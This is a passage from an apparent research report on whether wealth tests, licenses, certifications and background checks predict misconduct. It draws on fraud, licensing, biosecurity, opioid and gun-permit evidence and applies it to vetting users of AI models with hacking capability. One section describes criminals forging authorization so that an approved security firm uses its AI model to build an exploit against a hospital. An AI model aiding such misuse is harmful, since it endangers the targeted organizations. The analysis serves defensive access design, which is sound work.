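The study also included recordings of fraudsters' calls. Investigators had taken over elderly victims' phone lines and answered the calls themselves. In 128 transcripts, the team counted 1,103 uses of persuasion tactics, an average of more than eight per transcript. Fraudsters selling fake investments most often claimed to represent a well-known business, promised riches, or described other people who had already invested. None of these tactics requires the target to misunderstand how bonds or mutual funds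 work.

The team thought this was the most plausible explanation for its result, because a person can know a lot about financial products and still be unable to recognize manipulation. It also suggested that knowledge could sometimes backfire, since a fraudster who praises a victim's expertise makes the victim embarrassed to ask basic questions.

### Why a later study found the opposite

In 2019 the FINRA Foundation's *New Fraud Research* reported that people with low financial literacy were more likely to lose money to scams. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, which collects consumer complaints. Nearly half had not responded to the scammer, and nearly a quarter had lost money, $600 on average.

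The two studies covered different kinds of fraud, since many of the scams in the later one involved online purchases rather than investments. The 2006 team also compared victims with the general public, many of whom may never have heard a fraudulent pitch, while the later researchers compared people who lost money to a scammer with people who met one but lost none.

Both results can be true if fraudsters contact knowledgeable people more often because those people tend to be richer. Suppose fraudsters contact 200 of 1,000 knowledgeable people and 50 of 1,000 others. If 20 percent of the knowledgeable people contacted and 40 percent of the others contacted lose money, there are 40 knowledgeable victims and 20 others. In this example, knowledge halves the risk for people who are contacted, yet two-thirds of the victims are knowledgeable.

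The later comparison is in principle more useful for judging the accredited-investor rule, because an exam is supposed to help people once they receive an offer. But a $600 loss on a fake online purchase is very different from a $100,000 stake in a fund with manipulated accounts. Although the later study supports the idea that financial knowledge helps against scams in general, it doesn't show how much an exam would help in private offerings.

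Both studies have reporting problems. In the 2006 survey, only 20 to 60 percent of the confirmed victims admitted being defrauded, depending on how the interviewer asked. The later sample included only people who had chosen to report a scam. If wealthy or knowledgeable people are more embarrassed to admit a loss, surveys will understate how often they are defrauded.

### Why the cases cannot give a fraud rate

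A fraud rate for accredited investors would be the money they lost to fraudulent private offerings divided by all the money they put into private offerings. Court cases show part of the losses, but calculating the total invested would also require a count of honest offerings, broken down by type of investor, and no such count exists.

There are also few unaccredited investors to compare with accredited ones. Companies sell most private offerings only to accredited investors, so most victims of a fraudulent offering will be accredited too. That doesn't show that accredited investors are defrauded more often than unaccredited investors would be if they could buy the same offerings.

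Fraudsters also have more reason to target people with more money. If accredited investors were found to lose more than others, they might still be better at spotting fraud but face much more of it. If they were found to lose less, the reason might be their higher average education rather than their wealth.

To find out whether qualifying investors are harder to defraud, researchers would have to follow people who received the same offers, including those who declined. They would need to check each person's finances and knowledge before any purchase, not after a loss. They would also need to separate fraud from ordinary business failure, because an honest startup can lose all its investors' money. The study would have to run for many years, because the median Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' sample lasted about three years and the SEC charged GPB eight years after it began raising money.

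Researchers could use the wealth threshold to study whether the accredited-investor rule itself reduces fraud losses. A person with $1.02 million is probably much like a person with $980,000, but only the first can freely buy private offerings. Comparing the total fraud losses of many people just above and just below $1 million would give a rough estimate of how much access adds to those losses. Investors who exaggerate their wealth would make the estimate less accurate. If FINRA introduces its exam, researchers could make a similar comparison between people who barely pass and people who barely fail. That would show how access affects people near the passing score, but not how well the exam protects those who score far above it.

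### How criminals could use an approved AI user

The losses in these frauds show that a person can pass a wealth test, or know a lot about the subject, and still believe a convincing liar. An approved AI user could make the same mistake, and the harm would fall on someone else. Because the investors were the victims in all these frauds, their losses don't show whether wealthy people are more or less likely to misuse an AI model.

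Suppose a criminal poses as a hospital's IT manager and uses a forged letter of permission to hire an approved security firm to test the hospital's network. The firm uses its AI model to find a way in, builds a working exploit to prove it, and sends a full report to the criminal, who never had to apply for access to the model. The firm's staff are honest, skilled and who they said they were when they applied. Their physical security keys don't help, because nobody has stolen an account.

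Even if criminals deceived few honest users this way, those users could outnumber the malicious applicants who get through. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, a program admitted 8,982 honest people and 2 malicious ones. If criminals tricked 1 in 1,000 of the honest users each year, about nine a year would end up working for a criminal. The developer couldn't prevent this by screening applicants more closely for bad intentions, since these nine have none. The 1 in 1,000 rate is only an illustration, and the real rate can't be estimated from investment fraud.

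Criminals would have a reason to seek out approved users, much as fraudsters seek out people with money. Some would be easy to find, because developers publish the names of companies in their programs. The tactics in the 2006 recordings could also work on security specialists. A criminal could claim to represent a well-known company, or flatter a specialist so much that the specialist hesitates to ask who authorized the work.

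Before accepting a job, a security firm could call the target's owner on a number it found itself, rather than one from the client's letter. It could also have an employee who has never dealt with the client review the job before anyone uses the model.

Some evidence from consumer fraud suggests that outsiders can help. Among people in the FINRA Foundation's survey who said a third party, such as a bank teller, had stepped in, 51 percent avoided losing money. The figure doesn't show how many would have kept their money anyway. Fraud may also be harder for a reviewer at a security firm to spot than for a bank teller, because a forged request for a penetration test looks like ordinary work, while a large cash withdrawal by an elderly customer looks unusual.

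## Using a professional license as a test of skill and conduct

Requiring a license has improved the quality of work in at least one occupation, but a license is weak evidence that its holder will behave honestly. A person's record after they start work is better evidence. AI developers accept hacking certificates that test skill, but no published study appears to show that people who hold these certificates behave better than people who don't.

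### Midwives and mothers' deaths

Some of the best evidence for licensing comes from childbirth a century ago. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studies the years from 1900 to 1940, when many US states began to license midwives. Most women then gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife, so it is easier to connect a mother's death to the person who attended her than it would be in a modern hospital, where many specialists share the work.

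The researchers compared changes in maternal deaths in states that began licensing midwives with changes over the same years in states that didn't. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if all the benefit went to their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 percent.

Deaths from tetanus, and from infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when midwife licensing laws took effect, which suggests that states weren't simply improving hygiene at the same time. The laws also didn't coincide with a shift to hospital births.

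Requirements varied a lot. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an exam, while California required both an exam and a diploma from a recognized midwifery school. The table groups 18 states by their main requirement.

| Main requirement | States | Estimated fall in maternal deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 8 | 5 percent |
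| An exam | 5 | 5 percent |
| Graduation from a midwifery school | 5 | 13 percent |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Still, states with an exam did no better than states that only gave basic instruction, so much of the benefit may have come from teaching midwives rather than from excluding the weakest ones.

A license also limited what midwives could do. Several states prohibited them from using forceps or giving drugs, and some required them to call a doctor when a birth went wrong. The estimated fall in deaths was about 9 percent in urban areas and 4 percent in rural ones, though the rural result could be due to chance. By many accounts, officials enforced the laws more strictly in cities.

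A license shows that someone met their profession's standards, but some of those standards can be dangerous. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the period found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors may have attended more of the difficult births, but they also used forceps too often and carried infections from their other patients.

### Tradespeople hired online

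Licensing seems to do much less for people hiring someone to work on their home. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) analyzed transactions on a large website for home improvement services. Customers' choices depended more on reviews than on whether the website had verified the tradesperson's license. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied and didn't hire more often.

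One possible reason this result differs from the one for midwives is that the midwifery laws introduced licensing where there had been none, while the home services study compared stricter rules with looser ones. Basic requirements may prevent the worst mistakes, and stricter ones may add little. Dentistry fits this explanation. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that Air Force recruits from states with the strictest dental licensing had no healthier teeth than recruits from other states.

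The two studies also measured different things. A homeowner can see whether a new door closes properly but may not find out for years that the wiring behind the wall is unsafe. Customer satisfaction could therefore miss a benefit that a count of electrical fires would reveal.

Online customers also have reviews, which few mothers had when choosing a midwife in 1910. Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes, so a license may add little when a person's past work is easy to look up.

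Security testing is more like electrical wiring than door installation, because clients find the quality of the work hard to judge. A client who receives a report listing three flaws can't easily tell whether the tester missed a fourth, so good client reviews are limited evidence of skill. An independent test of competence could therefore be more useful for security testers than for painters or carpenters.

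### Misconduct by licensed financial advisers

Financial advisers have to pass exams before they can work, and their disciplinary records are public. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted criminal convictions, penalties from regulators, dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a payment to the customer, but not complaints that were still pending or that the adviser had won.

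On this measure, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median payment to a customer was $40,000. The records may include advisers who did nothing wrong but whose firms paid to avoid the cost of a dispute, and they omit misconduct that customers never noticed.

Among currently registered advisers with a record of misconduct, 27 percent had two or more offenses. If misconduct were random, about 2 percent of those advisers would have had a second offense. (The abstracts of both this version and the one Egan and colleagues published in 2019 put the share of repeat offenders at roughly one-third.) The risk of another offense was highest soon after the first and stayed above average for years.

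| Advisers | Chance of new misconduct in a given year |
|---|---|
| All advisers | 0.6 percent |
| One year after an offense | 11 percent |
| Five years after an offense | About 4 percent |
| Nine years after an offense | 1.5 percent |

All these advisers were licensed, so the license alone couldn't distinguish the ones likely to offend, but their disciplinary records could. The study's estimates imply that the 7 percent of advisers with a record commit about a third of each year's new misconduct. Admitting only advisers with clean records would therefore avoid a good deal of misconduct while refusing relatively few people. However, about 97 percent of those refused would not have offended again in a given year.

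Advisers who had passed the Series 65 or Series 66, the exams for giving investment advice, were about 50 percent more likely than the average adviser to commit misconduct. This is probably because passing lets them advise clients, which creates more opportunities to mistreat them, so the result may not be evidence against exams. Each additional qualification of another kind was associated with about a 5 percent lower risk of misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest that advisers with more qualifications may have more to lose if they are caught.

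### How advisers kept working after misconduct

Employers often punished advisers who broke the rules. In the year after misconduct, 48 percent of advisers left their firm, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, close to the 52 percent of other departing advisers who did. Overall, about three-quarters of advisers were still working in the industry a year after their misconduct.

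FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 financial advisers in 2015. At the average rate of misconduct, about 3,900 of the 644,000 registered advisers would have committed a new offense in a year. The comparison is rough, because some penalties will have been for older offenses and many new offenses were probably too minor for a ban. But it suggests that an adviser who broke the rules had a good chance of keeping the license.

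Misconduct usually did not end an adviser's career. Advisers who found new jobs tended to move to less desirable firms with lower pay. They also tended to move to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offense.

The value of an employer's recommendation therefore depends heavily on the employer. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct in 2015, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Oppenheimer said after the study came out that it had changed its managers and invested in compliance. AI developers face the same problem if they accept an employer's word that it has checked its staff, because a firm that tolerates misconduct can sign that statement as easily as a careful firm can.

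### Whether an ethics exam changes behavior

A change to the Series 66 exam created an unusual chance to test whether an exam's content affects how people later behave. Until the end of 2009, 80 percent of the exam covered rules and ethics. In January 2010 that share fell to 50 percent, and technical material, such as the features of different investments, made up the rest.

*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed the two versions of the exam and worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. If advisers who passed the newer version offend at the average rate of 0.6 percent a year, 60 out of 10,000 would commit misconduct each year, compared with 45 out of 10,000 who passed the older one.

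To check whether advisers who studied more rules were just better at avoiding accidental violations, the researchers looked separately at offenses such as fraud and theft, which nobody commits through ignorance of the rules. They found a lasting difference there too. Advisers who took the older exam were also more likely to leave Wells Fargo after the public learned that its staff had opened fraudulent accounts. In an MIT Sloan announcement, Sutherland suggested that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

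The effect was strongest among the least experienced advisers. Walsh explains in an MIT Sloan article, also called *Can ethics be taught?*, that the exam often made no difference to people who had already committed misconduct or who worked at firms where it was common. Everyone in the study had passed some kind of ethics exam, so the result doesn't show how advisers would behave without one.

An AI developer could teach new users when they have permission to attack a system and what to do with data they come across, then test them on it. That might prevent some careless misuse, such as a junior tester going beyond the part of a network the client agreed to have tested. It would do little against a determined criminal, who can learn the right answers and ignore them.

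### Exams and character checks for lawyers

The evidence in favor of exams is weaker for lawyers. In the 1980s four states abolished the "diploma privilege," which had let some law graduates practice without passing the bar exam. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema 2021) used the change to compare lawyers licensed with and without the exam. State disciplinary bodies publicly sanctioned the two groups at similar rates during the first ten years of their careers. Small differences appeared later and were still modest after twenty years.

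A harder exam doesn't seem to help much either. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* describes a comparison of states' pass marks with disciplinary records from 2013 to 2018, which found no evidence that higher pass marks went with less misconduct. This is unsurprising, since the bar exam mostly tests legal knowledge and reasoning. The Series 66 exam, by contrast, devoted at least half its questions to rules and ethics.

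States reject almost no bar applicants in the separate review of character and fitness. Many use a 36-page form with 45 questions, and they may interview applicants whose answers cause concern. Levin's *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)* (2023) revisits a 1985 study by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, which found that 41 percent of jurisdictions had rejected no one on character grounds and that the overall rejection rate was about 0.2 percent. More recently, the three states that published their refusals reported a total of two in a year. These figures don't include people whom the review may have discouraged from applying.

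Rhode argued that the review comes "both too early and too late." Most applicants have not yet faced the pressures and temptations of legal practice, but they have already spent years and a lot of money on law school, so examiners are reluctant to turn them away. She also found that examiners rarely learned anything useful from employers and that almost every applicant could produce references.

*A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline* tested whether the information on the form predicts misconduct, using lawyers admitted in Connecticut between 1989 and 1992. About 2.5 percent of them were later disciplined. Several items on the form were associated with a higher risk, including overdue credit accounts, traffic violations and large student loans. But because discipline was rare, even a warning sign that doubled the risk would raise it only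 to 5 percent. If the state refused everyone with that warning sign, 19 of every 20 people it turned away would never have been disciplined.

*The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015) calls the predictive power of the information the inquiry collects "extremely low." It also suggests that some warning signs may predict the kind of career a lawyer will have rather than a tendency to misbehave. For example, a lawyer with poor grades may be more likely to work alone, with less supervision and clients who may complain more often.

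An adviser with a recent offense had an 11 percent chance of another within a year, more than twice the chance of misconduct over the whole study for a Connecticut lawyer whose risk was doubled. Some of the gap may come from differences between the professions and in how regulators record misconduct. Still, past behavior in a job probably predicts misconduct better than personal history from before the job. An AI developer deciding whom to trust with hacking tools would therefore learn more from how an applicant has handled earlier security work than from a credit report or a traffic record.

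### The nurses who bought their diplomas

A credential can lose its meaning when its issuers stop checking what it is supposed to certify. In January 2023, federal prosecutors in Florida announced charges against 25 people over the sale of more than 7,600 fraudulent diplomas and transcripts from three nursing schools in the state. The buyers had not completed the required courses or clinical training, but the documents let them take the national licensing exam for nurses. Federal officials said about 2,400 of them, just under a third, had passed.

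The exam therefore stopped many of the buyers, though some may never have taken it. Those who passed knew enough to answer the questions. Some had already worked as nursing aides or practical nurses, which probably helped. But a nursing license is also meant to show that its holder has practiced on patients under supervision. A written exam can't check that, so the licensing boards relied on the schools, which had lied about it.

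The 2,400 passes may mean that the exam tests what matters and the courses add little. Investigators said in 2023 that they had found no evidence that these nurses had harmed patients, which fits this view. It is also possible that the missing training made care worse in ways nobody recorded, since a hospital may not notice that a nurse was slow to recognize a patient's decline. To find out which is right, someone would have to compare the care these nurses gave with the care given by properly trained ones.

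After the charges, state boards began to investigate the nurses and take away licenses. Some nurses objected that they had attended classes and earned their diplomas. Graduates who had done the work also came under suspicion because their school had sold diplomas to others. In 2025 prosecutors announced a second round of charges over diploma sales in Florida.

The case exposes a weakness in how AI programs check credentials. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with the issuer. That check would catch a homemade certificate but not these diplomas, because the schools were real and would have confirmed them. An employer who looked up one of the 2,400 in a state's license register would also have found a valid license. A developer that accepts a credential depends on every organization that contributed to it, including some the developer may not know about.

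Revoking the licenses repaired some of the damage, but only for employers who checked again. An AI program that checks a license only once, when the user applies, would keep serving that user after a board revoked the license. Checking again every few months would take little effort where the register is public.

AI can weaken other kinds of evidence even when nobody corrupts the issuer. The opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that institutions have long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and that AI breaks this connection because it produces such work at almost no cost. Anthropic, for example, accepts a redacted report from an earlier penetration test as proof of a tester's skill. An applicant could now ask a model to write a convincing report about a test that never happened. A call to the client would expose the lie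 if the client is real and willing to talk.

### What a hacking certificate tests

One of the certifications Anthropic accepts for its Red Team tier is OffSec Certified Professional (OSCP), from the private training company OffSec. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into several computers on a practice network, then another day to write a report on how they did it. A supervisor checks their identity and watches by webcam. The exam tests skill more realistically than a multiple-choice paper, and the supervision makes it harder for candidates to have another person or an AI model do the work.

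The exam doesn't test honesty. Candidates have permission to attack every computer in it, so the examiners never see how a candidate would treat a system that is off limits. OffSec doesn't require a criminal record check or a character reference. It can revoke the certification of someone who cheats or shares exam material, but this protects the value of the exam more than it protects the public.

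The original OSCP also never expires. In late 2024 OffSec added a version called OSCP+, which lapses after three years unless the holder renews it. The GPEN certification, which Anthropic also accepts, lasts four years. Its issuer, GIAC, has a code of ethics and can withdraw the certification from someone who breaks it. Some other security credentials are closer to membership of a profession. Candidates for the CISSP, a general security certification, need several years of experience and an endorsement from someone who holds a credential from its issuer, ISC2. ISC2 also hears ethics complaints.

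None of these is a license. US states generally don't require one for penetration testing, so a tester who loses an OSCP can keep working, though some clients and employers may insist on it. Singapore has required companies that sell penetration testing to hold a government license since 2022. It considers whether the people who run them are fit and proper, including whether they have convictions for dishonesty. A Singapore license is therefore better evidence of conduct than an OSCP, though it belongs to the business and doesn't certify each tester's skill.

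Research on other occupations offers only indirect reasons to expect certified testers to behave better. Someone who has spent months preparing for an exam may have more to lose, as Egan and colleagues suggest about advisers with several qualifications. But losing an OSCP is a much smaller loss than losing the right to practice, and OffSec can revoke it only after learning of the misconduct. The benefit Kowaleski and colleagues found came from studying rules and ethics, while the OSCP exam is almost entirely about technique.

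A study of certified testers would also need a reliable record of misconduct, and security testing has no equivalent of the public database that Egan and colleagues used. Criminal cases wouldn't be enough, because court records don't routinely show whether a convicted hacker held a certificate, and clients may prefer to dismiss a dishonest tester quietly. An adviser's next employer can look up past complaints, but a tester caught copying a client's customer data can still show a valid OSCP to the next employer or to an AI developer.

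## Vetting people for access to pathogens, drugs and firearms

Rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens, prescribe opioids or buy handguns exist mainly to protect people other than the applicant, so they resemble AI access programs more closely than the accredited-investor rule does. The best evidence that vetting can reduce harm comes from handgun permits. Researchers link Connecticut's introduction of a permit law to fewer gun deaths and Missouri's repeal of its law to more. The evidence on pathogens is much weaker because attacks are so rare.

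### How the US approves people to handle pathogens

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The Federal Select Agent Program, which health and agriculture officials run together, approves the institutions that hold these agents and the people who work with them.

An institution applies by listing the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. Under federal regulations, a certificate lasts at most three years and covers only specific agents and activities at one location. The institution must also appoint a Responsible Official, who has to be physically present to make sure that staff follow the rules. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered institutions,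 36 percent of them academic.

Each person then needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that disqualifies them. Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has been the subject of a formal ruling of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution
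- has a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
- is a citizen of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident
- acts for such a country's government or belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization

Officials may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years. The regulations separately require suitable training or experience, so the program does not treat scientific skill as evidence of good intentions.

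The FBI check rejects very few people. The table combines figures from the 2024 report and the Federal Select Agent Program's report for the year before.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals granted, including renewals | 2,796 | 4,210 |
| People refused | 17 | 18 |
| Refusals per 1,000 decisions | 6 | 4 |
| Appeals | 3 | 4 |
| Successful appeals | 1 | 0 |
| People with approval at the end of the year | 8,599 | 8,902 |

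The refusal rates are approximate because someone who works at two institutions can count as two approvals. The program has refused between 10 and 30 people every year since 2015.

In 2024, seven of the 18 people refused were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one had a formal ruling about their mental health and one was under indictment. The program did not list a terrorist connection as the reason for any refusal in either year. No one can tell whether any of the 35 people refused over the two years would have misused a pathogen. The check may discourage people who know they would fail, and laboratories have little reason to nominate them.

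Someone with a clean record who is planning an attack would pass. They might also avoid the program by using an agent that isn't on its list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no general federal law provides enforceable oversight of unlisted agents, and that federal policy usually doesn't cover privately funded research.

The program received no reports of theft in 2023 or 2024. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. Eight were record-keeping problems, and the other involved material that the laboratory later recovered. But an inventory can't reliably detect theft by an insider. Bacteria multiply, so a scientist could take a trace from a sample and grow more elsewhere without leaving an obvious gap in the records.

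### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked since 1980 at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed it in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

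If the FBI is right, the attacker was Ivins, an insider with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. The Select Agent Program did not begin until 2003, so its checks could not have prevented the attack. But Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after that, when the law required approval. Psychiatric treatment alone doesn't disqualify anyone under the federal rules, so the records check could easily miss a history like his.

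The scientific evidence against Ivins was weaker than the Justice Department suggested. Investigators had linked the letters to a flask of spores at Fort Detrick because the two shared several genetic mutations. At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed this evidence in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The committee agreed that the flask could be the original source, but noted that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility the FBI had not thoroughly examined.

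The spores in the letters had not come straight from the flask, either. Someone would have had to grow new spores from those in the flask and purify them. The committee couldn't determine how much skill this took, and thought it might have taken between two days and several months. It did not review the rest of the FBI's evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

Even a certain match would have identified a flask rather than a person. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes spotty security at the laboratory and says many people had access to anthrax.

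### What the Army missed in his psychiatric history

A federal judge authorized a panel, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health and look for ways to prevent another attack. According to CBS News' *Panel*, a 2011 Associated Press report, the panel concluded that he already had a diagnosable mental illness when the laboratory hired him. It thought his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance and therefore from access to anthrax.

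The laboratory missed this history partly because it relied on Ivins to report it, and he left it off his annual medical forms. But he had given investigators a psychiatrist's name and signed several waivers that would have let them see his records. They never interviewed her or read her notes. His colleagues also failed to report his decline in the last months of his career, when he came to work with a black eye after a drunken fall.

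The panel's conclusions warrant caution. Its chairman had consulted for the FBI on the anthrax investigation. An article in The Hospitalist warned that both consulting on the case and chairing the panel could bias an expert's opinion, and that unpleasant details about Ivins might persuade readers of his guilt. The panel was also looking back at one man whom the FBI had already blamed. Many people have psychiatric histories, and almost none of them carry out anthrax attacks.

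According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

Suppose one of the 8,902 people with approval at the end of 2024 were planning an attack, and a psychological test flagged 90 percent of attackers and 5 percent of everyone else. The test would probably flag the attacker, but it would also flag about 445 innocent people. Colleagues who notice a sudden change in someone's behavior have more specific evidence, but that evidence helps only if they report it.

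### How the rules for laboratory staff changed

The Army issued new rules on July 28, 2008, the day before Ivins died. They listed traits that could disqualify someone from working with dangerous agents, including arrogance, inflexibility and mood swings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008). If applied strictly, the list could exclude many scientists who are difficult but harmless.

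The Army's personnel reliability program already combined background checks with random drug tests and continuing evaluation of each employee's health and conduct. Slides for a meeting of the NSABB (2008), the government's advisory board on biosecurity, stressed that passing a security risk assessment was not the same as being reliable. Officials in the Army program could suspend someone's access while they looked into a concern, so they didn't have to choose between ignoring it and ending the person's career.

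Civilian rules changed more slowly. A 2010 White House executive order directed officials to rank agents by how much harm an attacker could do with them, and to consider extra checks on staff with access to the most dangerous. The resulting regulation, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (Federal Register, 2012), requires laboratories to assess people before giving them access to these "Tier 1" agents and to monitor them afterward. Just over half of registered institutions now have approval for at least one Tier 1 agent.

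Staff who work with Tier 1 agents must report concerns about themselves and their colleagues, and laboratories must train them to do so. These rules address two of the failures in Ivins's case, his own omissions and his colleagues' silence. Staff also need separate permission for access outside normal working hours. But each laboratory designs its own suitability assessment, so some are probably more thorough than others.

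The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* calls personnel security one of the most difficult and controversial subjects in this field. Someone who expects to lose their job after seeking psychiatric help may avoid treatment or hide it. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Military* (2008), an Army general said that tighter controls had made another attack much more difficult, but he couldn't rule one out.

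### Opioid prescribing by approved doctors

A doctor in the United States needs a state medical license to practice and a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe opioids. The license is evidence of training, while the registration lets the agency trace prescriptions to a particular doctor. The DEA can revoke a registration if, for example, the doctor commits a drug felony or loses the state license.

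Doctors who pass both checks still prescribe very differently. *Opioid Prescribing Patterns Among Medical Providers in the United States* (Kiang, Humphreys and colleagues, 2020) used insurance records to compare hundreds of thousands of prescribers. In 2017 the top 1 percent accounted for 49 percent of all opioid doses and 27 percent of opioid prescriptions. At least half of those in the top 1 percent one year were in it again the next, so a regulator could have identified many of them from their past prescribing.

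Writing many opioid prescriptions isn't proof of misconduct, since a cancer specialist may treat hundreds of people in severe pain. Prescriptions for other drugs are also concentrated among a few prescribers. Chen, Humphreys and colleagues (2016) found in Medicare records that the top tenth of opioid prescribers wrote 57 percent of opioid prescriptions, while for all drugs together, the top tenth of prescribers wrote 63 percent.

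Dhalla, Mamdani and colleagues (2011) ranked family doctors in Ontario, Canada, by how often they prescribed opioids. The top fifth had written the last opioid prescription for about 63 percent of the patients in the study who died of opioid-related causes. Much of that share may reflect how many prescriptions these doctors wrote, so it doesn't show that each prescription was more dangerous.

Emergency rooms allow a fairer comparison because patients rarely choose their doctor. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients who saw different doctors at the same hospital. All the doctors were licensed, but those who prescribed opioids most freely gave them to 24 percent of patients, while the most cautious gave them to 7 percent. Over the following year, 1.51 percent of the first group's patients became long-term opioid users, compared with 1.16 percent of the second group's.

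Training seems to explain some of the variation. Schnell and Currie (2018) found that general practitioners from the lowest-ranked US medical schools wrote almost three times as many opioid prescriptions a year as those from Harvard. A license does not distinguish between the two groups. But the schools also admit different students, so better teaching may account for only part of the gap.

Some of the worst prescribers worked in Florida's "pill mills," clinics that sold opioids to people with little or no medical need. In 2010, 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices were in Florida. The state began to regulate pain clinics, police raided many of them, and a new law stopped most doctors from selling these drugs directly. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) reported that oxycodone overdose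 deaths fell by 52 percent between 2010 and 2012.

The crackdown probably helped, but in 2010 the maker of OxyContin also introduced a version that was harder to crush and inject. Heroin deaths rose over the same period, as some users switched drugs. Total overdose deaths still fell by about 17 percent, so the switching seems to have undone only part of the benefit. Florida acted mainly against people who already had permission to prescribe, rather than making a medical license harder to get.

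### Handgun permits in Connecticut and Missouri

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run a background check on each buyer, but it generally doesn't require one for private sales. Under a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer must first get a permit from the police or another authority, and both dealers and private sellers must see it, though they may not always check.

Connecticut began requiring permits for all handgun purchases in 1995. Buyers had to apply in person, give fingerprints, pass a background check and complete at least eight hours of safety training. The law also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21.

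Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, estimated what the state's gun homicide rate would have been without the law. They built a weighted average of several other states' rates that closely matched Connecticut's before 1995, then used it to predict Connecticut's rate in later years. Over the law's first ten years, the actual rate was about 40 percent lower than predicted. Homicides without guns showed no similar drop, which makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation.

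This estimate depends heavily on Rhode Island, which made up almost three-quarters of the mixture. Rhode Island has so few murders that a handful of extra killings there can make Connecticut's law look more effective. Critics such as the economist John Lott also objected to ending the study in 2005. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) later extended the analysis to 2017 and estimated a smaller decrease, about 28 percent.

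Missouri made the opposite change in August 2007, when it repealed a requirement that handgun buyers apply to the county sheriff for a license. *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) compares the change in Missouri's homicide rates with changes in other states, adjusting for differences such as unemployment, poverty and policing. The repeal was associated with a 23 percent rise in gun homicides through 2010, or roughly 60 more deaths a year, while homicides without guns did not rise.

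Gun-tracing data suggest how the repeal could have caused this. Before the repeal, about 56 percent of the guns that Missouri police recovered and traced had originally been sold in the state. Within a few years, more than 70 percent had. We would expect this increase if criminals who had been getting guns from out of state found it easier to buy them locally.

Lott pointed out that Missouri's murder rate was already rising before the repeal. The state expanded the right to use deadly force in self-defense at the same time, which could have raised gun homicides by itself. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) tried to account for differences in earlier trends by comparing Missouri with two groups of neighboring states, one with higher gun homicide rates and one with lower. They still found that gun homicides rose by about a fifth.

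| Change in the law | Gun homicides, original study | Gun homicides, McCourt and colleagues | Gun suicides, Crifasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adds a permit (1995) | 40 percent lower | 28 percent lower | 15 percent lower |
| Missouri repeals its permit (2007) | 23 percent higher | 47 percent higher | 16 percent higher |

The last column comes from a 2015 study by Crifasi, Meyers and colleagues. The larger Missouri figure from McCourt and colleagues covers more years, including the unusually violent period in St. Louis after 2014, so the repeal may not explain all of it.

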